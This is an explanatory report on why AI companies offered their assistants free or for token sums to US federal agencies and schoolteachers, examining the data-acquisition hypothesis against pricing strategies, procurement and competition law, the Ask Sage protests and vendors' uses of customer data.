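# Free AI tools for schools and governments as a data acquisition strategy

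## The free offers and the argument about them

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that takes a request in ordinary language and returns text, computer code or images. Businesses usually pay per user or by the amount of use. But since August 2025, these companies have supplied their assistants to US federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency and given American schoolteachers free accounts. A zero-price offer is one that is free or made for a token sum.

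Critics suspect that free assistants are a data acquisition strategy. They think companies want the questions, drafts and files that public staff type in or upload, because they could not easily buy or collect such material for their models elsewhere. Others think the companies are counting on a paid contract later. The difference matters to a buyer because the first concern calls for a clause that forbids training on its data, while the second calls for a cap on the renewal price.

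### What the companies offer, and to whom

The federal offers run through OneGov, the programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software prices for every agency at once. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) announced the first offer in August 2025, which priced ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organisations, at $1 per agency for a year. In its own announcement, GSA urged other American AI companies to follow. Anthropic matched the $1 price, and three other companies went lower. Google asked $0.47 later that month (GSA, 2025), xAI asked $0.42 for its Grok models in September (GSA, 2025), and Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, asked $0.25 in November (GSA, 2025).

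Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months, but only to agencies with its paid G5 licence (GSA, 2025). Meta charged nothing, according to SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. Amazon's cloud business offered up to $1 billion in credits across all agencies, according to GSA's *OneGov IT* catalogue.

The table gives the offers' opening terms. Most of the federal end dates come from GSA's *Buy SI* price list, which the agency updated on 25 November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI.

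| Offer | Opening price | Who may use it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | Federal agencies | Ended September 2026; discount on usage since |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for up to a year | Federal agencies in all three branches | Ended October 2026; discount on usage since |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Federal agencies | 28 February 2027 |
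| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free for up to 12 months | Federal agencies with a G5 licence | Sign-up closed September 2026 |
| Grok for Government (xAI) | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Federal agencies | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency for 18 months | Federal agencies | March 2027 |
| ChatGPT for Teachers (OpenAI) | Free | Verified US school educators and staff | June 2028 |
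| Claude for Teachers (Anthropic) | Free | Verified US school educators, singly or through a school or district | 30 July 2028 |

Agencies now pay by use for ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT is 50% off under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), and Claude is 40% off, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google's 47-cent price for Gemini has lasted longer. The deal lapsed on 15 November 2026, and Google then extended it for the second time, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

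Reports differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per user or $1 per agency. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) both give the price as $1 per user. GSA's launch announcement gave it as $1 per agency, which is better evidence of the opening price because GSA negotiated the deal. The confusion may have started in GSA's own catalogue, which in May 2026 listed ChatGPT at $1 per user although GSA and OpenAI had both announced $1 per agency. An agency of 50,000 people would pay $50,000 at the per-user price and $1 at the per-agency price. Both are token sums compared with the standard government licence fee OpenAI gives, which is $15 per user per month before usage charges.

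The Claude offer was also interrupted for a month. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the head of GSA's acquisition service declared the offer terminated on 27 February 2026 (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic to its purchasing channels (GSA, 2026).

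Teachers got their offers a little later. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) announced ChatGPT for Teachers, free until June 2027 for verified staff of American K-12 schools, and warned that the price might change after that. The company has since extended the free period by a year. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was working with more than 100 school organisations in 30 states, which employ over 300,000 educators and staff. Anthropic followed in July 2026 with *Claude for Teachers*, at first free for one year from sign-up and now free until 30 July 2028. On 28 August it added a version that a whole district can adopt, described in Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026).

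Neither product is open to pupils, but Google's Gemini is. Since 2025 Google has included it in the free edition of Workspace for Education, the package of mail, document and classroom tools that many schools already had. Abroad, OpenAI names the education ministries of Estonia and Greece as partners but gives no price for either. Estonia's programme, AI Leap, covers upper-secondary pupils and their teachers. Greece began with a pilot in secondary schools.

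### How a hosted assistant handles a prompt

Nearly all of these are hosted assistants, which run on computers the vendor owns or rents. When a teacher asks for a quiz on fractions, her browser sends the request, or prompt, to a data centre, along with any file she has attached and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model produces the quiz there, and her browser displays it. Meta's Llama models are an exception. Anyone can download them, so an agency can run one on its own computers without sending any prompts to Meta.

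Each token takes computing time, so the vendor pays for chips and electricity even when the user pays nothing. With older free software, such as a word processor, an extra copy costs the maker almost nothing. Long jobs cost more than short ones, and newer assistants do long jobs. Anthropic, for example, suggests that a teacher have Claude review the day's exit tickets (short checks at the end of a lesson) at four o'clock every school day and adapt the next day's plan. It also puts five-hourly and weekly limits on free teacher accounts. In an interview cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Greg Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, said he expected renewal prices to start from each agency's recorded usage and the computing cost of that usage.

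The vendor keeps records of all this. Some are customer content, meaning the prompts, uploaded files and answers, which the vendor must store so that a teacher can reopen last week's conversation. Others are telemetry, or technical records of clicks, errors and timings. Answering a prompt does not itself change the model. Engineers change it by training it on stored conversations or users' ratings of answers, which adjusts its weights. A vendor can therefore hold years of a school's content without training on it, and the contract determines whether training is allowed.

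A product team can learn useful things from chat records without training a model on them. For example, OpenAI analysed what educators asked ChatGPT between 1 January and 16 July 2026, using a method it describes as privacy-preserving, and counted more than 1.9 million messages about time-saving tasks. About 900,000 of these were about report cards and progress reports, and 800,000 were about lesson planning.

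### Controllers, processors and two kinds of account

Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how data is used, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. If a school district hires a payroll firm, the district is the controller of its staff's salary records and the firm is the processor. Under European law, a processor that uses the records for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. An AI company that calls itself a processor is therefore making a substantial promise not to train its general models on a school's essays for its own benefit, since doing so would make it a controller for that use.

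Anthropic makes that promise on the support page for *Claude for Teachers*, where the teacher who opens an individual account is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. This arrangement is an awkward fit because a teacher can decide what happens to her own lesson plans, but the school is usually in charge of her pupils' records. Anthropic therefore tells teachers who lack authorisation from their school or district to leave out identifiable student information. On 28 August 2026 it also replaced its launch post's original examples of analysing student data with examples using de-identified data. Such data has had names and other direct identifiers removed, though people can sometimes still recognise the pupil.

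The type of account also affects who can see a person's conversations, who can delete them and what the vendor may do with them, even if the model is the same. Consumer accounts come under the vendor's terms for the general public, while institutional accounts come under terms written for organisations, schools or governments. The free teacher accounts are institutional, even when a teacher signs up alone. In a district's Claude organisation, for instance, the district's primary owner can turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats. Once the district has verified its email domain, nobody can open a new personal account with a district address, though a teacher can still open one with a private address.

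That last route is common in government. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. When GSA announced the Perplexity deal, it noted that individual federal users could already use the company's public service without a contract or subscription. An agency may therefore have a strict agreement for its institutional accounts while some of its work passes through consumer ones.

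### The argument that public bodies pay in data

Critics seldom spell the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. The vendor forgoes revenue and expects a return.
2. The deployment gives the vendor data that it could not otherwise get.
3. That data is worth the subsidy.
4. The institution gives away something that is not its to give, or that it cannot later withdraw.

The vendors did give up revenue, but the amount is hard to estimate. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to $400 per employee. If GSA measured those savings against list prices, the figure is an upper limit on what the vendors gave up, because few agencies would have bought a licence for every employee at full price. "Reached" also means only that these employees have access to the tools, and some may not use them.

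It is less clear whether the vendor expects a return. Drew Bent of Anthropic told Education Week (2026) that the company's education team has no revenue goals and hopes to keep the teacher product free. His statement covers only that team, and a company can want goodwill or future customers without setting the team a target. In a sceptical commentary carried by the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, the writer could find no business sense in Claude for Teachers. The commentary's privacy complaint is about the documents teachers upload to prove their employment, which are data about the teachers and have little to do with what happens in class.

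OpenAI already had 800 million weekly users when it launched ChatGPT for Teachers, and it described teachers as some of the earliest and most active of them. It hardly needed a special product to see a request for a fractions quiz. A public deployment might give vendors data they could not otherwise get, such as pupils' records, case files and internal memoranda, which careful staff would never paste into a consumer account. GSA advertised the federal version of Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The idea that free offers are a data acquisition strategy is most plausible for this kind of material, but this is also the material vendors have promised most firmly not to train on, so much depends on the wording of the contracts and on whether anyone checks that vendors comply.

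The claim that the data is worth the subsidy is about amounts, and the $400 ceiling gives a rough idea of them. A vendor that received only telemetry and some feedback would have to value them very highly for data alone to explain the price.

The premise about what an institution may give away is a moral objection to the exchange, not an explanation of why a company proposes it. It could hold even if the data were worthless to the vendor. Pupils and benefit claimants did not choose the assistant, and the district or agency may have no right to trade information about them. When a district stops using Claude, Anthropic undertakes to delete its copies of the district's data within 30 days, except where the law requires it to keep them. But if a model has already been trained on the data, what the model learned from it will be hard to remove, even after the files are deleted.

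Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, is a prominent critic of the federal prices. She agrees with other critics that the nominal price is not the full cost, but her argument has little to do with data collection. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the true costs arrive later, as agencies come to depend on the tools and lose their bargaining power.

### The vendors' account

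The companies say the offers give public servants access to good tools. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in the launch announcement that government should not have to choose between capability and affordability. For schools, the company argues that teachers lack the time to prepare small-group work and lessons adapted to each pupil, though they know both help.

The offers include staff training and technical help. OpenAI supplied federal employees with introductory courses, xAI promised engineers to help agencies install Grok, and OpenAI is part of a five-year programme with the American Federation of Teachers that aims to reach 400,000 educators. OpenAI offers limited evidence of the benefits. It says state employees using ChatGPT in a Pennsylvania pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. It also reports that 93% of participants in its summer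 workshops for teachers said they left with something they could use again, but this reflects their opinion of the workshops and is little evidence of any benefit to pupils.

Another explanation for the low prices is that they let agencies try the tools before buying them. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that OneGov had let agencies learn how the tools could support their workforces and "plan for continued use". This is a sensible reason for a low opening price, and GSA also recommends pilots. But it advises buyers to start with a small user group and measure the results, so access for millions of employees is unusually broad for a pilot.

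The vendors do not deny that they learn from their public customers. An xAI co-founder said the company wanted to "deeply understand the needs of our government", and OpenAI has told school districts that their feedback will help shape the product. Both remarks describe a benefit other than money, which a company can gain without breaking any promise it has made about training. Neither remark is an admission that the company trains on anyone's files.

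## Why a company would charge a public body nothing

A company that gives its product away may want paying customers later, sales of another product, data or influence, or it may simply want to help. It can have several of these aims at once, and its announcements are weak evidence of which matters most. The terms of the offer are better evidence, because different aims need different terms. For example, a company needs permission to train a model on an agency's files, and it needs the free period to end if it wants a paid contract.

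The table lists seven possible reasons. Penetration pricing means selling below cost at first to win customers who will pay later. A loss leader is a product that a company sells at a loss to bring in buyers for its other products.

| Reason | What the company hopes to gain | What one would expect to see if it were the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration pricing | Customers who pay later | A fixed end date and a paid plan to follow |
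| Loss leader | Sales of other products | A free product that requires, or comes with, something the customer pays for |
| Barter for data | Material for training models | A right to train on customer content, and weaker privacy terms for free customers than for paying ones |
| Winning future customers | Habits that pupils carry into adult life | Accounts for pupils as well as staff, and an easy move to a personal account on leaving school |
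| Reputation and political favour | Prestige and friendlier officials | Joint announcements tied to government policy, and little concern about how much anyone uses the product |
| Denying rivals a customer | Weaker competitors | Exclusivity clauses or minimum purchases |
| Philanthropy | The benefit to the recipients | No paid plan to follow, and most help for those least able to pay |

Some of these signs fit more than one reason. For example, an offer with a fixed end date could come from a company that plans to start charging or from a charitable programme with a limited budget.

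### What the terms suggest

The federal offers from OpenAI and Anthropic look most like penetration pricing. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, told agencies that the $1 Claude offer would expire after 10 August 2026 and that their access would end with it. Anthropic later pushed the date back. When the ChatGPT offer ended, OpenAI moved agencies to a 27-month agreement at half price, which GSA called "the next logical step" now that agencies were using AI in their regular work. Anthropic's 40% discount runs until January 2029, according to GSA's price list. Both companies also extended the discounts to state, local and tribal governments.

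Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She added that some agencies had already used the deals to negotiate their own contracts.

Google's offer looks more like a loss leader. The 47-cent deal also gives agencies 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services, as Will reports, and it builds on an earlier 71% discount on Workspace, according to GSA. An agency that builds its systems around Gemini may well buy computing and storage from Google too. But FedScoop also found a notice on Carahsoft's Gemini page that customers must renew at a per-user price, which suggests penetration pricing. Microsoft's free Copilot is a clearer case of a loss leader because an agency could get it only with a paid G5 licence.

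The terms don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI is trading free tools for data. OpenAI promised not to train on what federal employees type or on the answers they receive, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT is coming for teachers* reports a similar promise for the teacher version, but with the words "by default". In the opinion piece *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, Shadid (2025) worries about the same phrase in OpenAI's promise to business customers. The worry is reasonable because someone can change a default, and how much the promise protects users depends on who can change it and how.

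The end of the $1 prices is further evidence against a data motive. If OpenAI had set the price low to get agencies' data, it would have had a reason to keep it at $1 for as long as staff kept using the product. Instead it began charging by use, which gives agencies a reason to use the product less. OpenAI's promise not to train on agency data already applied in the first year, which counts against the possibility that it wanted only that year's data because later examples of the same tasks improve a model less.

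In schools, the motive of winning future customers fits Google best, because it lets pupils use Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic keep pupils out of their teacher products, so they can reach those future customers only through what teachers recommend or demonstrate. Philanthropy is harder to rule out for these two companies. Both have given teachers a longer free period than federal agencies got, and Anthropic's education team says it has no revenue goals. But both offers have an end date, and teachers in wealthy districts get the same free account as teachers in poor ones. OpenAI has already extended its offer once, from June 2027 to June 2028, and Anthropic's ends in July 2028. What the companies charge teachers after that will be better evidence of their motives than the current terms.

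Companies probably made the federal offers partly to win political favour. GSA (2025) announced the OpenAI deal as direct support for the White House's AI Action Plan and tied the Google deal to the same plan. Shadid argues that a federal contract also makes AI companies more credible to other buyers, and accepts that the government may have used its influence to get low prices. If Anthropic hoped for protection, it got little, since the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026, as Tillipman recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The designation is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive six months earlier, because the company could not have foreseen it.

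The companies showed little sign of trying to shut one another out. GSA offered competing assistants side by side, and an agency could take several of them for a few dollars in total. OpenAI's current agreement has no minimum order and no spending commitment. The fall in opening prices, from $1 in August 2025 to $0.25 in November, seems more likely to reflect each company's fear that agencies would try its rivals' assistants but not its own.

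### When a free year pays for itself

A calculation shows how a free offer can make money even if the vendor collects no data. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any vendor's accounts.

A zero price alone does not prove a data motive, because a vendor can profit from a free offer without training on any prompts. Suppose an assistant costs $8 a month per user to run, so a free year costs the vendor $96 per user. The customer then pays $20 a month for 60% of the original users for two years. Each paid user brings in $12 a month above cost, so the average margin per original user is 0.6 × $12 × 24 = $172.80. After subtracting the $96, the vendor makes $76.80 per original user.

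The result depends heavily on the renewal rate and the serving cost. The next table gives the vendor's profit or loss per original user, with the price still at $20 a month for two years.

| Monthly serving cost | Cost of the free year | 30% renew | 60% renew | 90% renew | Renewal rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $48 | +$67.20 | +$182.40 | +$297.60 | 12.5% |
| $8 | $96 | −$9.60 | +$76.80 | +$163.20 | 33.3% |
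| $12 | $144 | −$86.40 | −$28.80 | +$28.80 | 75% |

A higher serving cost makes the free year more expensive and reduces the margin on every paid month. With 60% renewal, the offer loses money once the serving cost passes about $10.91 a month. Above $13.33, it loses money even if every user renews. At a cost of $12 and 60% renewal, the vendor would need another $28.80 in value per user to break even. That value could come from data, but it could also come from sales of other products or a benefit to the company's reputation.

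The calculation leaves out customers who would have bought the product anyway. Suppose the customer would have paid for 20% of these users for all three years. Without the free offer, the vendor would have earned 0.2 × $12 × 36 = $86.40 per user, which is more than the $76.80 it earns with the offer. The free year is worthwhile only if the customer would otherwise have paid for fewer than about 18% of users. Free offers therefore make most sense where few people would otherwise have bought the product, which was probably true of most federal agencies in 2025.

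The renewal rate is the hardest number for a vendor to predict. GSA counted more than 120 orders for its discounted AI products by May 2026, according to FedScoop, but a vendor can learn very little from a $1 order about what the agency would pay later. A vendor can expect a higher renewal rate when switching costs are high, since customers will then put up with a higher price.

The move to charging by use shifts the financial risk of heavy use from the vendor to the agency. If a heavy user costs $30 a month to serve, the vendor loses $10 a month on that person at a flat $20 price. When the vendor charges for each token, it no longer has to guess how much each person will use, and the agency has to budget for that use instead. Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester warns that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the bill, Wilkinson reports.

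### The federal rule on buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026) defines buying-in as submitting an offer below anticipated costs while expecting to recover the loss later. The company may expect to increase the contract amount after the award, for instance through unnecessary or overpriced changes, or to receive follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices".

An initial loss is therefore not enough to make an offer buying-in. In the example above, the vendor gives away a year that costs it $96 and later charges $20 a month. If other customers also pay $20, it is hard to call that price artificially high. The definition would fit much better if the vendor expected to charge the agency $35 because its staff could no longer manage without the product. The renewal prices for ChatGPT and Claude are discounts, so they do not appear to be buying-in, though a discount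 is weak evidence if the list price itself is too high.

The regulation does not prohibit buying-in either, but it requires the contracting officer, who signs for the government, to stop the company from recovering its losses through change orders or follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". Cost analysis means examining what the work costs the seller. This safeguard is weak for commercial software because other federal rules generally exempt sellers of commercial products from providing certified cost data. An officer who does not know what a prompt costs OpenAI will struggle to tell whether a renewal price includes last year's losses.

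The other safeguard, a price commitment, suits AI tools better. The regulation advises the government to get one for as much of the programme as is practical, through either a multiyear contract or priced options, which let the buyer order more later at a price fixed now. GSA could have asked each vendor in August 2025 to state its prices for the second and third years. A year later, with the three biggest offers a month from expiry, FedScoop found no public plan for renewing them. Jessica Tillipman cites the buying-in rule in her criticism of the OneGov prices.

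The government is rewriting its purchasing regulations, but the interim text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps the buying-in rule's definition and duties almost unchanged. Under rules proposed in June 2026, any section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless officials renewed it, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The buying-in rule could expire this way if no statute requires it.

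### Limits on accepting free services

A federal agency cannot accept everything a company offers for free. The Antideficiency Act, the law that stops agencies from spending money Congress has not provided, bars officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to prevent people from working for an agency without being asked and then demanding payment.

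The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, and the Justice Department both read this ban narrowly. They distinguish voluntary services, which it prohibits, from gratuitous ones, which the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to charge for. A software company can therefore give an agency a free trial if it waives payment first, but it cannot start supplying the service without an agreement and send a bill at the end of the year.

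A federal agency generally needs a statute before it can accept a gift of money or property, because it may not add to the budget Congress gave it without legal authority. A $1 purchase avoids most of this difficulty because the agency is buying something at an agreed price. That may be one reason so many of the offers cost a token sum instead of nothing. These limits do not bind school districts, which follow state law and their own boards' policies on gifts.

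Congress designed these rules to keep control of public spending, and they do little to regulate what a company learns from a free product. A vendor could waive payment correctly and still draft terms that give it broad rights over the data. Any limits on those rights have to come from privacy law and the contract.

### When a low price breaks competition law

A very low price can also be illegal if a company uses it to drive out competitors. American courts call this predatory pricing and apply a test that the Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). The plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and that the seller had a dangerous probability of recouping its losses by later charging more than a competitive price. The Court reasoned that customers benefit from the low price if the seller does not recoup its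 losses.

The $1 offers would probably meet the first part of the test, since a dollar will not cover a year of computing for a whole agency.

Recoupment would be much harder to prove. In the worked example, the vendor earns back its free year at $20 a month, but that does not count as recoupment if $20 is an ordinary competitive price. The plaintiff would have to show that rivals were likely to leave the market and that new ones could not easily replace them, which would be difficult with several large companies selling assistants to the same agencies. The test is also poorly suited to lock-in, because a vendor might overcharge one agency that finds it too hard to leave, even while its rivals do good business elsewhere.

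European law is stricter about the price but applies to fewer companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. In *AKZO* (1991), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company's prices are presumed abusive if they are below average variable cost, which includes only costs that rise with output. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *France Télécom* (2009), a case about cheap broadband, the court confirmed that the European Commission need not prove that the company could recoup its losses.

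A claim in Europe would therefore depend mostly on whether the company is dominant. A company with a small market share can give its assistant to every school in a country without breaking this rule. Google and Microsoft would be at greater risk if a regulator found them dominant. Dominance in markets other than AI assistants might also count, since both companies have strong positions in other software that schools and governments buy.

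### The Ask Sage protests

One company, Ask Sage, challenged the $1 prices. It sells generative AI products to government customers, and its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, was once the Air Force's chief software officer. On 15 August 2025 it filed two protests with GAO, which also hears complaints about federal contracts. The protests were against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, and Ask Sage soon filed a third against Google's, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

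Ask Sage's main complaint was about price. Federal rules require agencies to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market, and Chaillan argued that $1 for unlimited use was not a commercial price. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) also quotes his objection that the deals gave agencies "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage said that the prices would lock agencies in and make later competition harder. Chaillan had a commercial interest, since an agency with a $1 assistant has less reason to buy one from his company, but his question about later years was fair.

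The protests also raised security concerns. Ask Sage said that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, and that neither product met the rules for export-controlled or sensitive unclassified information. GSA had itself granted ChatGPT Enterprise an authority to use, which indicates that a product has met security requirements. The September 2026 agreement with OpenAI covers models in FedRAMP-authorised environments, so this complaint is now somewhat weaker.

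Finally, Ask Sage pointed out that OneGov was supposed to favour direct deals with software makers, yet GSA had gone through Carahsoft. GSA had created the $1 price by changing the price list in a contract Carahsoft already held, and GAO does not generally review changes to existing contracts. GAO dismissed the ChatGPT protest on that ground in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), issued on 18 December.

Ask Sage tried to use an exception for changes beyond the scope of the original contract. GAO replied that only an actual or prospective bidder for Carahsoft's contract could make that argument. Ask Sage was a supplier that sold its products through Carahsoft, and GAO held that possible harm to a supplier's sales was not a direct enough interest. GAO dismissed the Claude protest the same day for the same reasons.

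Chaillan accused the government of "circumventing proper competition" through loopholes, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). GAO had not decided whether the prices were lawful, whether they would lock agencies in or whether the products were secure enough. Under GAO's reasoning, a rival reseller would be more likely to get those questions heard than a rival AI company that sells through Carahsoft. But a reseller may be reluctant to challenge the kind of deal it would like to carry itself.

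## What counts as acquiring data

A vendor acquires data, as this report uses the term, when it uses customers' text, files or activity for its own purposes and keeps something from that use after the customer has left. It might keep the text itself, a model trained on the text, or only a percentage in a report. This definition is more useful than one that counts merely receiving prompts and files, which would include every vendor of a hosted assistant and every email provider.

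Vendors usually promise not to train on a customer's data. That promise prevents some kinds of acquisition and leaves others open.

### Eight ways to gain from one essay

Suppose a teacher pastes a pupil's essay about a family divorce into a free AI tool and asks for comments on the writing. The vendor trains on customer content if it adds the essay and the model's comments to a set of examples and adjusts a model's weights to fit them. The weights hold mostly general patterns, but models sometimes memorise whole passages. The vendor can leave the essay out of its next model, but the only reliable way to remove it from the current one is to retrain that model without it.

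When a teacher clicks thumbs-down under the assistant's comments on an essay, she gives the vendor a rating it can train on. The vendor can use many such ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. A rating means little without the exchange it refers to, so the essay is usually sent with it. A teacher who knows that her school's contract forbids training may not realise that the vendor treats feedback separately.

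In human review, an employee or contractor reads the exchange, perhaps to investigate a complaint or check for abuse. Even a provider that never sells conversations shares data from them with human-review firms, analytics services and suppliers of safety tools, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. Contracts and data protection law typically limit what those firms may do with the data.

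A safety filter is often a smaller model that sorts prompts and answers into acceptable and harmful ones. If the filter wrongly blocks the divorce essay, engineers can add the essay to the filter's training examples. Doing so trains a model, though not the one that wrote the comments. Schools have good reason to want accurate filters. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that the privacy agreement Microsoft signed with the American Federation of Teachers' academy makes an exception for some safety-related data.

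Telemetry would record that the teacher attached a file, waited nine seconds and closed the window. With thousands of such records, a vendor can find and speed up a slow step without looking at any essays. In automated classification, by contrast, a model processes the text of the exchange and labels it, for example as feedback on pupils' writing. The vendor can then count the labels and discard the text.

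A research partnership adds data from outside the chat. If the school supplies exam marks, researchers can test whether pupils who received a certain kind of comment later wrote better. Neither the school nor the vendor could have learned that from its own records.

Finally, engineers can make synthetic data by having a model generate new exchanges based on real ones, then training on the results. An invented exchange may contain an essay about a different family but keep the typical mistakes of a thirteen-year-old and the teacher's way of asking for help. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing this in its studies of education, but a promise not to train on customer content may not rule it out.

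| Use | What leaves the institution's control | Can the vendor undo it? | Does a promise not to train prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer content | The text and what the model learns from it | Only by retraining the model | Yes |
| Training on ratings | The rating, usually with the exchange attached | Only by retraining the model | Only if the promise includes feedback |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer reads | It can delete copies, but the reviewer may remember | No |
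| Building safety filters | Examples of flagged text | Only by retraining the filter | Often unclear |
| Telemetry for product improvement | Records of behaviour, usually without text | It can delete the records, but the improvements remain | No |
| Automated classification | Labels and counts | Rarely, once it has added the counts together | No |
| Research partnership | Records that link use to results | It can delete the records, but the findings remain | No, unless the records go into training |
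| Synthetic data | The patterns of real exchanges, and sometimes details | Hardly ever, because nothing ties an invention to its source | Unclear, since the vendor trains only on invented text |

"Training" has a narrow sense, adjusting a model's weights, and a broad one, using data to change how the model behaves in any way. OpenAI's study mode, which guides students through a problem, runs on written instructions that the company gives the model, as OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains. If OpenAI found from classified conversations that students give up after the third hint, its staff could rewrite those instructions and change the tutoring for every user without adjusting the model's weights.

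### What OpenAI learned from 1.9 million messages

OpenAI used automated classification to count educators' messages about time-saving tasks. Besides messages about report cards and lesson plans, OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 100,000 about plans for substitute teachers and more than 100,000 about teacher evaluations. These four kinds of paperwork account for roughly all the messages counted.

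The 1.9 million messages span 28 weeks, which is about 68,000 a week. At the height of the school year, Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework, nearly 7,000 times as many. Most of what OpenAI can observe about education therefore comes from people studying, and ChatGPT for Teachers does not admit pupils. OpenAI does not say how many of these 1.9 million messages came from ChatGPT for Teachers and how many came from consumer accounts. If most came from consumer accounts, the company would have learned nearly as much without offering the free product.

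The classifiers can detect what learners do in a conversation as well as its topic. Among conversations in which people tested themselves, 58% included the learner's own attempt at an answer and 36% included a check for misconceptions. OpenAI calls these figures internal estimates and acknowledges that its wider homework analysis cannot yet distinguish productive practice from looking for quick answers.

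By the definition above, OpenAI did acquire something when it learned which documents teachers most want help with. That knowledge could guide the design of new features, and OpenAI used the numbers to promote its work in schools. But it did not need to keep anyone's report cards to produce the count, and a survey of a few thousand teachers could probably have produced a similar ranking. The count is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI gave the product away to get data.

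OpenAI also learns from teachers without looking at their chats. At its summer workshops, company mentors worked beside teachers on lesson plans and timetables, which OpenAI says "show us where teachers lose time". It expects its engineers to use those observations. A clause about customer data would barely restrict what a vendor's staff notice while helping a customer.

### Anthropic's studies of universities

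A vendor can learn a great deal about an institution that has never signed a contract with it. To study university staff, Anthropic (2025) took conversations from free and paid consumer accounts with higher-education email addresses, then used a model to pick out those about tasks such as writing a syllabus or grading. This left about 74,000 conversations from an 11-day period, according to WYSU (2025), a public radio station. These were about 1.5% of all conversations from such addresses, so there must have been nearly five million in total.

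Anthropic's tool Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. The researchers read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. They found that 57% of the selected conversations were about developing curricula, 13% about academic research and 7% about assessing students.

An earlier study of students began with a million conversations and kept 574,740 from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users but 5.4% of American students, so the data cover some departments much more than others.

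The universities had no say in either study, because their staff and students had accepted consumer terms as individuals. Anthropic therefore acquired a detailed picture of academic work without having to give the universities anything. Christakis (2026), who compares five consumer chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that consumer terms reserve broad rights that most users will never read about.

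However, the staff study had gaps that a free teacher product could fill. Anthropic did not collect users' occupations at the time, so it had to infer from the text who was an educator. The study left out schoolteachers because it selected accounts with higher-education addresses. Claude for Teachers solves both problems because Anthropic verifies that each user works in an American school. If the terms let the company classify those users' conversations, it can use them to study schoolteachers.

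### Estonia's national programme

Estonia's AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) could give a vendor more unusual data, because it connects what pupils type with how well they learn. The programme gave upper-secondary teachers premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025. In January 2026 it opened a tutoring app based on ChatGPT to about 20,000 pupils. The programme's own presentation reports that 154 of 156 schools joined (TI-Hüpe, 2026). If a pupil requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first prompts the pupil to say what the essay is for, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

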